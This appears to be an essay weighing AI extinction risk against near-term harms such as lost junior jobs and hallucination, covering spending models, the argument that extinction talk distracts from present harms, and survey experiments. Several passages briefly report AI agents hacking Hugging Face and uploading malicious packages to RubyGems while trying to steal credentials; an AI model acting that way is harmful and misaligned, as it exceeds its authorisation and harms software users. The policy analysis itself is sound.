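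The million jobs are a round number, because the entry-level gap compares groups of occupations and doesn't measure how many jobs AI has eliminated. Most people who miss out on a junior job earn something elsewhere, so a loss of $50,000 each is probably too high for one year. But if the loss lasted ten years, the equivalent cut in risk would rise to 0.015 percentage points. The example leaves out the cost of hallucination, because nobody knows the total, and it also ignores AI's benefits. The $3,400 trillion is about 110 times the country's annual output, so no one could pay it.

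A more serious gap is that comparing harms measures the size of each problem, while choices depend on what extra money achieves. In the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to hire a junior, a subsidy of just over 15,000 led to a hire that made the economy 25,000 better off. If those figures were in dollars, $1 billion would pay for about 65,000 subsidies and produce a gain of about $1.6 billion. To do as much good, a safety program with the same budget would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.00005 percentage points, or one in two million.

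Nobody can measure a fall in risk from 1% to 0.99995%, so a laboratory that spent the billion couldn't show that it had lowered the risk at all. If its research also helped companies build stronger models sooner, it might have raised the risk. The subsidy has a smaller potential benefit, but a government could check within a few years whether firms had hired more junior staff.

### How much Jones thinks society should spend

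The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, deals with this gap by making assumptions about what spending would achieve. He also values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10–20 years, that amount could justify spending 5–10% of income annually if the spending removed the risk entirely. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

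In his baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. After spending equal to X years of GDP, the remaining risk is:

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^X

In the model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending did too little. Gilson (2026) reported in January that Jones advised spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

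Jones's baseline recommendation seems to contain a mistake. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare the benefit with one year of spending, although the plan lasts ten years. With all ten years counted, the baseline case would justify spending only if the risk exceeded roughly 2.4%, so Jones's percentages are probably much too high.

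Jones's broader conclusion, that society spends far too little, could still be right. The 5% median from the 2023 survey is above 2.4%, and the first few billion dollars might achieve much more than he assumes, because so little safety research has been done. Using a separate model, Growiec and Prettner (2025) found in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the risk, even on estimates as low as Yann LeCun's, which they represent as 1%.

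### Choosing among several existential risks

Catastrophic AI risk also competes for money with pandemics, asteroids and other threats to human survival. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out how to divide a budget among such threats. Humanity has to survive all of them, so the chances of surviving each one are multiplied together. With a 90% chance of surviving AI and a 98% chance of surviving pandemics, the chance of surviving both is about 88%.

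Suppose s is the chance of surviving a particular risk and a is how much spending the whole budget on it would add to that chance. The money should go first to the risk with the lowest s/a. A risk therefore deserves more money if spending works well against it or if humanity is unlikely to survive it. Elga and colleagues give the example of two risks with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than doubling the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both risks is then 9% × 40% = 3.6%, rather than 4% × 80% = 3.2%.

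In one experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

At the probabilities most experts give for AI catastrophe, how well the money works matters much more than which risk is larger. If the chance of survival is 90% for AI and 98% for pandemics, AI is five times as dangerous and should get the money first if it would do equally well against either. But pandemics should come first if money works just 9% better there. For someone like the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of doom from AI above 95%, spending on pandemics would have to work about 20 times better to come first.

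Near-term harms add up instead of multiplying, because a wrong diagnosis hurts a patient whether or not a graduate elsewhere finds a job. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people are wrong to divide money between preventing extinction and reducing near-term harms.

### When tiny chances swamp everything

Comparing harms by expected loss can lead to absurd conclusions when the stakes are high enough. In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You don't believe it, but if the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet looks like a good bet even if there is only a tiny chance that the stranger keeps the promise.

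Price grants that this worry is reasonable but considers it irrelevant to AI, because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. That is true of the risk itself, but the one-in-two-million reduction in risk that would justify the safety program is tiny and rests on guesswork. Supporters can answer that big efforts consist of many small contributions. If $100 billion lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9%, each billion would account for 0.001 percentage points on average, 20 times the reduction needed to justify the program. This is a good reply only if there is some reason to expect that $100 billion would lower the risk to 0.9%.

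### Future generations

If people who haven't been born yet count, a thousand future generations as large as the present one would raise the expected loss in the worked example from $34 trillion to about $34,000 trillion. Hardly any sacrifice by people alive today would then be too great.

Philosophers disagree about whether future people should count. Thorstad cites some who deny that adding people makes the world better, and others who worry that our descendants might suffer. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments can leave the question open. In their view, a democratic government can't base its policy on the longtermist argument, which gives great weight to the far future and would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. But they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The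 worked example likewise counts only Americans who are alive now. In Jones's model, adding just one future generation the size of the present one nearly doubles the recommended spending, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

### Who bears the harm, and whether it can be undone

Extinction would kill everyone, junior workers included. Job losses fall on a fairly small group of young people, while customers and shareholders may gain from the automation. Losing $50,000 also hurts a new graduate more than it hurts a wealthy investor, but giving the graduate's loss five times the weight only raises the equivalent cut in risk to about 0.007 points. A better argument for helping the graduates is that people who gain from a change owe something to those who lose from it, whatever other dangers exist. The same principle applies to catastrophic risk, because AI companies keep the profits from a technology that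 could endanger everyone.

One reason to be more cautious about extinction is that it can't be reversed. A government that neglects training can start subsidizing it five years later, although some of the graduates who missed out may never catch up. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible.

But delay can also lead to deaths if AI would have cured diseases. In earlier work, Jones found that people might rationally accept fairly large risks of extinction if AI also reduced mortality. Growiec and Prettner are much stricter, and in their baseline they would accept a one-time extinction risk only below 0.28%, even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year.

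Some people think we should help definite victims before possible ones. Expected loss already accounts for this uncertainty because it multiplies the number of deaths in a catastrophe by its probability, and a 1% chance of 340 million deaths still amounts to 3.4 million expected deaths. But many people feel a stronger duty to someone who is suffering now than to a large number of people who will probably be fine, and we can't prove them wrong with arithmetic. It can also be unclear whom AI has already harmed. If a client loses in court because their lawyer cited a case that AI invented, AI is certainly partly to blame, but a graduate who can't find a job may never know whether the cause was AI, interest rates or something else.

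### What a comparison can settle

If we multiply losses by probabilities and value every life at $10 million, a risk of extinction above about one in 70,000 outweighs a million junior jobs missing for a year. All the estimates in the table are far above that, so experts' disagreement over whether the risk is 1% or 10% doesn't affect which harm is larger in expectation. It does affect how much to spend, as the error in Jones's baseline shows. Better evidence about which safety measures work would help more than another survey of probabilities.

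How much risk is acceptable depends partly on values. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* presents a survey of 111 national security experts. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the institute reports that 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Two experts could agree on the probability but set different thresholds because one fears losing to China more than the other. Forecasts also can't determine how much unborn people count, or whether a government may deny help to today's graduates because the same money might slightly improve everyone's chance of survival.

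## The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Warnings of extinction could leave a government no time for a jobs policy, even if the expected harm from extinction is greater than the harm from losing entry-level jobs. Young workers would then lose out whether or not the warnings were true. Critics have made this distraction argument since extinction became front-page news in 2023, but they blame different people for the distraction, and their versions of the argument depend on different facts.

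### From 2023 to autumn 2026

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, executives and investors signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from the people who control it. Weeks later *Nature* published the editorial that Price attacked. According to Swoboda and colleagues, its editors complained that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

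That summer, Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines*, counting the editors among critics who wanted to set existential risk aside or treat it as a problem for the distant future. Brauner and Chan also replied that summer, arguing in their *TIME* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

In 2024 Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, supported the argument. He said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention and dismissed much of the talk about its future as speculation. Meta is one of the largest companies building AI, so some of the argument's proponents can't have wanted his support, and the industry was evidently not united in promoting fear of extinction.

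*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who said in November 2025 that AI was "already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power. The paper argued that after 60 years nobody had seen AI improve itself recursively or act strategically against its makers, so people should become more skeptical of a near-term catastrophe. That argument has become harder to make since AI began to speed up its own development and a swarm of agents hacked Hugging Face.

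Two articles published on September 14, 2026, both in left-leaning American publications, show how far those events divided the critics' natural allies. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" for companies to avoid dealing with known harms. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, listed a series of break-ins by AI agents. In one, according to researchers, OpenAI's agents uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a repository of code used across the software industry, and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI called the agents' actions benign. Futrelle concluded that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. A break-in like this is both a present harm and a possible warning of something worse, so it doesn't fit the old contrast between present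 harms and future risks.

### What each critic claims

Mollick makes the mildest complaint. He told Mills that if the panic about AI settles on "it's going to kill us all", nobody will be able to talk about anything else. He doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, and his argument assumes only that the public conversation has limited room. His evidence is his own impression of that conversation, in which he hears a lot from technologists and surprisingly little from workers and managers.

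In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Goodman (2026) reports Gebru's view that AI company leaders who market their systems as all-knowing are lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws". Gebru calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. If a chatbot invented a drug dose and a patient died, a court could treat the chatbot as a defective product, like a car with bad brakes. Lawmakers who thought of it as a mysterious new intelligence might instead let its makers write special rules for it. A law that shielded companies from such lawsuits would be the clearest proof that Gebru is right.

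Marcus thinks that people who sincerely fear extinction have helped the companies they are afraid of. He says a decade of this talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time they hear that AI could kill everyone. He adds that none of the safety research these campaigners sponsored has produced a working solution to the core problem. But he also warned in October that AI would cost lives and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework was enough, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

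The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to the forecast of extinction itself. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes their book *The AI Con*, which calls doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin". Both groups, they write, believe that AI is inevitable and will be autonomous and powerful. Bender and Hanna consider the evidence for the doom scenarios thin or even nonexistent.

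If Bender and Hanna are right about the evidence, time spent on extinction is wasted even if it leaves plenty of time for everything else. Much of the disagreement over distraction is probably about how likely extinction is, since people who agreed on that would have little left to argue about. A premise isn't false just because two groups share it, and not all doomers think AI is inevitable. Coxon, for example, raised the possibility of a ban on improving models, which would make no sense if nothing could stop that improvement.

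AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems, makes the most philosophical case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could inform each other. They think this becomes impossible once longtermists multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future generations. In that calculation, anything that affects only people alive today, including a violation of someone's rights, counts for almost nothing.

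This is a good objection to that calculation, but not to every comparison of expected losses. In the worked example above, which counts only Americans alive today, a billion dollars of training subsidies could do more good than a billion dollars of safety research, depending on how much the research lowers the risk. People who compare losses this way can take extinction seriously without deciding in advance that reducing the risk of it always takes priority.

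### The argument in formal terms

Swoboda and colleagues collected the versions that appear in newspapers and blogs and rebuilt them as a single argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects.
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they advocate self-regulation.
   - It lets AI companies frame the public debate around future risks.
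   - It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI is causing today.
3. Talk of existential risk therefore distracts from those harms.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, although they allow that some distraction may occur. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His affiliation is a reason to check the objections carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong. A bigger limitation is that the evidence stops in 2024.

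The formal version also includes more claims than critics need. Any one of its four effects would be enough if it were large. Gebru could drop the claim about investment, for example, and Marcus could drop the one about legislators.

### Hype and investment

Swoboda and colleagues cite a report that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the resulting boom made more people worry about extinction. They add that new investment could also pay for work on current harms.

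A critic could reply that fear of extinction helped to create OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence was part of the motivation for founding the company. If so, the doomers may share responsibility for the boom even if ChatGPT set it off, because without them OpenAI might not have existed to release ChatGPT. This is the best support for Marcus, though it concerns the beliefs of a few founders.

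His claim that investors respond to each new warning is harder to defend. Lennard, who shares many of his suspicions, notes that AI stocks fell in the days around the September warnings. Share prices fall for many reasons, and private investors may have reacted differently, but a fall is not what one would expect if such warnings attracted investors.

### Executives and self-regulation

Executives were prominent in the 2023 debate, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and charities also signed the extinction statement. They also argue that executives owe their influence to money and power. Tobacco and energy companies, for example, dominated debates about their own products by playing down the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues concede that executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from current harms, but they don't think talk of extinction causes the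 distraction.

Critics had much better examples to cite by the autumn of 2026. On September 23 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Six days later President Trump and leading executives, including Amodei and Musk, signed safety standards at the White House. The standards were voluntary, which is close to what Gebru predicted.

In October *Politico* published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been quietly circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A federal judge would decide. AI companies could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend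 on the result. The law would also override certain state rules on disclosure and incident reporting.

Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe, did try to write the rules for its own industry, but the loudest objections came from the people most afraid of catastrophe. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised changes.

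The episode supports Gebru's charge of regulatory capture better than it supports the distraction argument. If companies are weakening the rules against catastrophe as well, then the companies, rather than concern about extinction, are holding back action on present harms. The White House ceremony is consistent with this reading. In the remarks Goodman quotes, Trump praised the executives and America's lead in AI and didn't mention extinction.

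### How companies frame the debate

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies steer the conversation toward future risks. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline, because present failures hurt the brand. That July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to a US regulator that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting risks. Swoboda and colleagues reason that a company trying to frighten the public would not silence employees who want to report risks. Frightening the public would also be risky for a company, since it invites regulation.

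Since then, executives have become much more willing to talk about danger. Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for a slowdown in September 2026. Lennard finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Müller and Spielkamp explain why this kind of risk might suit a company. Its profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about profits. A lawsuit over a chatbot's false statement, by contrast, costs the company money this year.

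Their reasoning works for distant warnings that don't require anyone to act now. It works less well for Amodei's proposal, because slowing down the improvement of models would cost Anthropic sales unless its rivals slowed down too. Coxon also said that executives tone down their fears in public, which is the opposite of exaggerating them to get attention. And Amodei has spoken about current problems, since he has warned about jobs. The criticism is stronger if it is about emphasis. A chief executive who speaks for an hour about superintelligence and a minute about invented citations still gives listeners the impression that superintelligence is the bigger worry.

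### What legislators work on

The philosopher Thorstad has argued that politicians use existential risk to distract from their failure to deal with current harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply with counterexamples. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. Britain's AI Safety Summit did concentrate on existential risk, but international meetings tend to address global problems, just as climate summits focus more on warming than on local air pollution.

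They admit that a different kind of law, one that puts no burden on companies until AI reaches some future level of ability, would be a distraction. Anthropic's draft is fairly close to this. Nobody could use it to block a model on the grounds that it invents medical facts or that employers are replacing trainees with it, and few hallucinations will ever meet the draft's threshold of 50 deaths. If Congress passed such a law and then considered AI dealt with, that would be the outcome Mollick fears.

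Congress may or may not stop there, but the states haven't. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that favors a cautious approach, describes "a big wave of state policy" on immediate harms. Her examples include children's safety online and chatbots that worsen mental health crises. This shows that politicians can work on both kinds of harm at once, although her examples don't include hallucination in professional work or junior hiring.

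### From these effects to distraction

Swoboda and colleagues attack the second premise most directly. They argue that even if all four effects occur, more attention to one cause does not always leave less for another. A person who thinks about how AI could lead to disaster will consider many routes, including some that begin with present harms. They also report that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as talk of extinction spread.

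That last observation doesn't show whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because attention to both could grow either way. Suppose a legislature holds 10 hearings on AI and jobs one year and 15 the next, while hearings on extinction rise from 2 to 20. Without the extinction hearings, there might have been 25 on jobs, in which case talk of extinction displaced 10 of them. Or there might still have been only 10, because fear of extinction made AI a major topic. Neither critics nor their opponents can prove their case from these totals alone.

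### Why Narayanan gave the argument up

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the critics in May 2023, has since said that he was wrong about distraction. He said so in 2025, when a survey experiment found that headlines about existential risk didn't make people less worried about immediate harms, but he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for a different reason.

Narayanan distinguishes two ways that talk of extinction might distract from present harms. It might change individual opinion, as when a person reads about killer AI and stops caring about biased hiring software. It might also hinder the advocacy coalitions that lobby for laws, even if no individual changed their mind. For instance, a senator who cared equally about both problems might have time to meet only one delegation. The survey experiment deals with opinion, and *Anthropomorphism in the age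 of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiment does not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

Narayanan thinks the coalitions haven't suffered either. He sees many cases since Biden's 2023 order in which people worried about AI safety and people worried about AI ethics benefited from each other's efforts, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

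His judgment deserves some weight, because he had publicly argued the opposite and gained nothing obvious by changing his position. His main example is weaker now, since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. But he has newer support from later that year, when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht recalls in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that everyone who cared about any harm from AI could unite against the moratorium, because it would have blocked all the laws they favored.

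Leicht, who writes about AI policy, concludes from this that labor unions and child safety groups will readily help defeat a bad law but have little reason to support a specific measure against catastrophic risk when they could have one that deals only with their own concern. If so, Narayanan may be right that these groups can help stop laws but too optimistic that they will help write them.

### The argument in reverse

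Leicht worries about the reverse, that attention to present harms will distract from catastrophic risk. As AI enters people's lives, they first notice its effects on jobs and children, and politicians respond to those concerns. The resulting laws rarely do anything about catastrophic risk. If advocates of AI safety try to add a useful clause to someone else's popular bill, Leicht expects that clause to be among the first to be cut.

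Leicht's argument depends on the final negotiations over a bill. A lobbying fund with $100 million can't defeat a popular child safety bill, but it can get one obscure section about advanced models removed, because the child safety groups won't risk the whole bill to save that section. After a few such defeats, he fears, these groups may stop inviting AI safety advocates, whose presence attracts hostile lobbyists.

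A company that wants to avoid lawsuits could plausibly find extinction a convenient topic, but opponents of a law on catastrophic risk can use present harms in a similar way. While California was debating SB 1047, the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley said that a more useful bill would be narrower and address "specific near-term harms", according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Newsom's veto also relied partly on the claim that smaller, specialized models could be just as disruptive.

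The reverse argument has to pass the same tests, starting with causation. The AI industry opposed SB 1047 almost unanimously, and Newsom also worried about burdening the state's companies and slowing innovation. He might well have vetoed it even if nobody had mentioned near-term harms. Swoboda and colleagues make the same kind of objection when they attribute executives' influence to money, and it is just as strong here.

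Leicht also saw no obvious way for catastrophic risk to become a more pressing political issue, and doubted that even a warning shot, meaning a frightening but survivable incident, would be enough. But Futrelle describes new demands for regulation in Washington in the summer of 2026, after Coxon's thread, and Hashim wrote that October that the opportunity for AI policy felt "wide open". Leicht was too pessimistic, and worries about jobs clearly didn't prevent the change. Since passing a law is much harder than demanding one, he could still be right about the final bargaining.

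The claim about talent is the weakest part of the reverse argument. It assumes that a researcher who works on bias or unemployment would otherwise work on extinction risk. Transformer suggests that AI safety has few women partly because the field ranks near-term social problems low, so some of the people who work on those problems were probably never available to it. In any case, most AI talent works on building AI. In September, for example, two researchers left Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and their move took nobody away from AI ethics.

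Some campaigners go further and see near-term worries as a way to get people concerned about extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people are feeling the effects on jobs and daily life now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Events in Congress give him some support. Bernie Sanders, a senator best known for attacking billionaires, met Yudkowsky and a colleague in February 2026 and later hosted a panel on AI as an existential threat. His concern about economic power seems to have led him toward the issue of extinction rather than away from it. Bender and colleagues think he fell for the industry's story.

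Leicht's own remedy shows that the two causes can conflict. He proposes a deal in which Congress passes strong, narrow rules for the most advanced models and in return overrides some state AI laws, including laws on other subjects. He advises safety advocates to leave out the usual language about current harms, because it would make the deal less attractive to their opponents. People worried about catastrophe would then be giving up protections that matter to people with other worries. This is a better example of what the critics fear than any of the four alleged effects, and it could happen without hype or bad faith.

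### When attention is limited and when it grows

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) states the distraction argument as a claim about finite talent, funding and attention. These are scarce wherever the total is fixed in advance. In a two-hour hearing, an hour on engineered viruses is an hour unavailable for discussing trainee accountants' jobs. A foundation with $10 million for AI research must turn down some applicants, and a doctoral student can write only one thesis.

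Even when the total money or time is fixed, one cause takes from another only if the other would have received that share. A donor who gives solely to prevent extinction would not otherwise have funded work on fake citations. Totals that are fixed this month may also change by next year. For example, a committee with only two hours for a hearing can schedule more hearings if its members are worried enough.

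Concern about one problem is most likely to strengthen concern about another when the same measure would help with both, such as a way to tell whether a model is guessing. *Mind the Gap!* points out that AI ethics and AI safety both study, under different names, how to understand opaque models and how people can supervise them. It also helps if people blame both problems on the same cause. McCoy describes job losses and surveillance as symptoms and unaccountable executives as the disease. Someone who accepts that diagnosis can protest against both at once.

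Experiencing a near-term harm may also affect how seriously people take catastrophic risk. Someone who loses a job to AI has learned that it is capable, and may find it easier to believe that a stronger version could be dangerous. Hallucination could either raise or lower concern. A lawyer whose chatbot invents a case might conclude that companies can't control what they build, or that something so unreliable will never take over the world.

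## Evidence on whether the two concerns compete for attention

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber suggested that people can worry about only so much at once, so when one worry grows, others shrink. She developed this idea, which researchers call the finite pool of worry, to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. It seemed to hold during the 2008 recession, when people became more doubtful about climate change. If it also holds for AI, people who become more afraid of extinction should care less about invented citations or trainees' jobs.

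The COVID-19 pandemic provided a bigger test. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) questioned the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, the average rating of how serious it was for them and their families fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger future threat to the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

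People did talk about climate change less. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. Spisak, State and colleagues found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (2022) that Facebook users in the United States shared 80% fewer links about climate change as the virus spread. Sharing recovered briefly in autumn 2020, during record wildfires.

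Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but worried about it as much as before. The researchers conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed, citing studies in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic or during wars.

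If the pandemic findings carry over to AI, warnings of extinction would make people talk less about jobs but leave them just as worried about them. That would still be a problem for anyone who wants a jobs policy, because politicians respond to what people talk about. But the comparison is loose because a virus and a warming climate are separate problems, whereas AI is the source of both extinction risk and job losses, so news about one may remind people of the other. The pandemic also disrupted everyone's daily life, which no warning about superintelligence has done.

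### The headline experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the survey research that Arvind Narayanan cited when he gave up the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited different people for each experiment: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

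The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short lead text. A second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They realized that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately about likelihood (will this happen within ten years?) and impact (how significant would it be if it did?). In the third study, they asked all three questions.

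The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings, with P values in brackets. A P value is the probability of getting an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and the P values are corrected because with so many tests a few will look significant by chance.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
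| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | — | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1–10) | — | — | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | — | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1–10) | — | — | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | — | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | — | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

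The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so they had evidently paid attention to them. Their ratings of immediate harms mostly rose slightly or stayed the same. Even after reading about extinction, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The impact rating in Study 2 is the one result that doesn't fit the paper's title. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly misses the usual 0.05 significance threshold after the correction. This would be a plausible kind of distraction, since someone who has just read about extinction may still believe that AI will produce biased hiring decisions but think they matter less.

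Study 3 didn't repeat the result. Its rating rose by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, based on the uncorrected P value of 0.45. The headlines therefore probably didn't lower the rating by more than 0.2 points out of ten. Averaging the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 points, which could easily be chance. The studies weren't identical, though. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and everyone in that study rated only one statement of each kind, while participants in Study 3 rated them all. Hoes and Gilardi's statement that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is more accurate than their title.

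The experiments also leave a lot untested. Participants saw five headlines once, while critics worry about years of coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they never had to choose between them. One group read headlines about immediate harms, but the article doesn't report whether this made them less concerned about extinction, so Leicht's worry that immediate harms distract people from extinction risk remains untested.

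### What people say would make them act

Another experiment, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did force people to choose. It tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely to.

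Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18–24.

The method only shows how messages rank against each other, so a message can come last and still move many people. Picking a message in a survey is also much easier than calling a senator. People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs may therefore be better at getting people's attention than at getting them to protest.

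Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, though both are about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues think people may be put off by how abstract extinction is rather than by how bad it is. They add that people avoid reminders of death, but acknowledge they haven't tested this explanation for AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want governments to reduce catastrophic risk. They recommend starting with the issues of jobs and children, then using the public's anger to win measures such as independent audits, which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that such a campaign could stall after winning a superficial measure, such as age limits for chatbots. The test also took place almost a year before the warnings of September 2026, and a message about extinction might do better today.

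Both concerns compete more with other issues than with each other. In a June 2025 survey described in the same paper, about 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A voter who stops worrying about AI and jobs may be more likely to start worrying about a war than about superintelligence.

### The public in 2026

Most Americans now say they have both concerns. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 80% of adults in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workers. If both figures are 80%, at least 60% of adults gave both answers.

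In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so by themselves.

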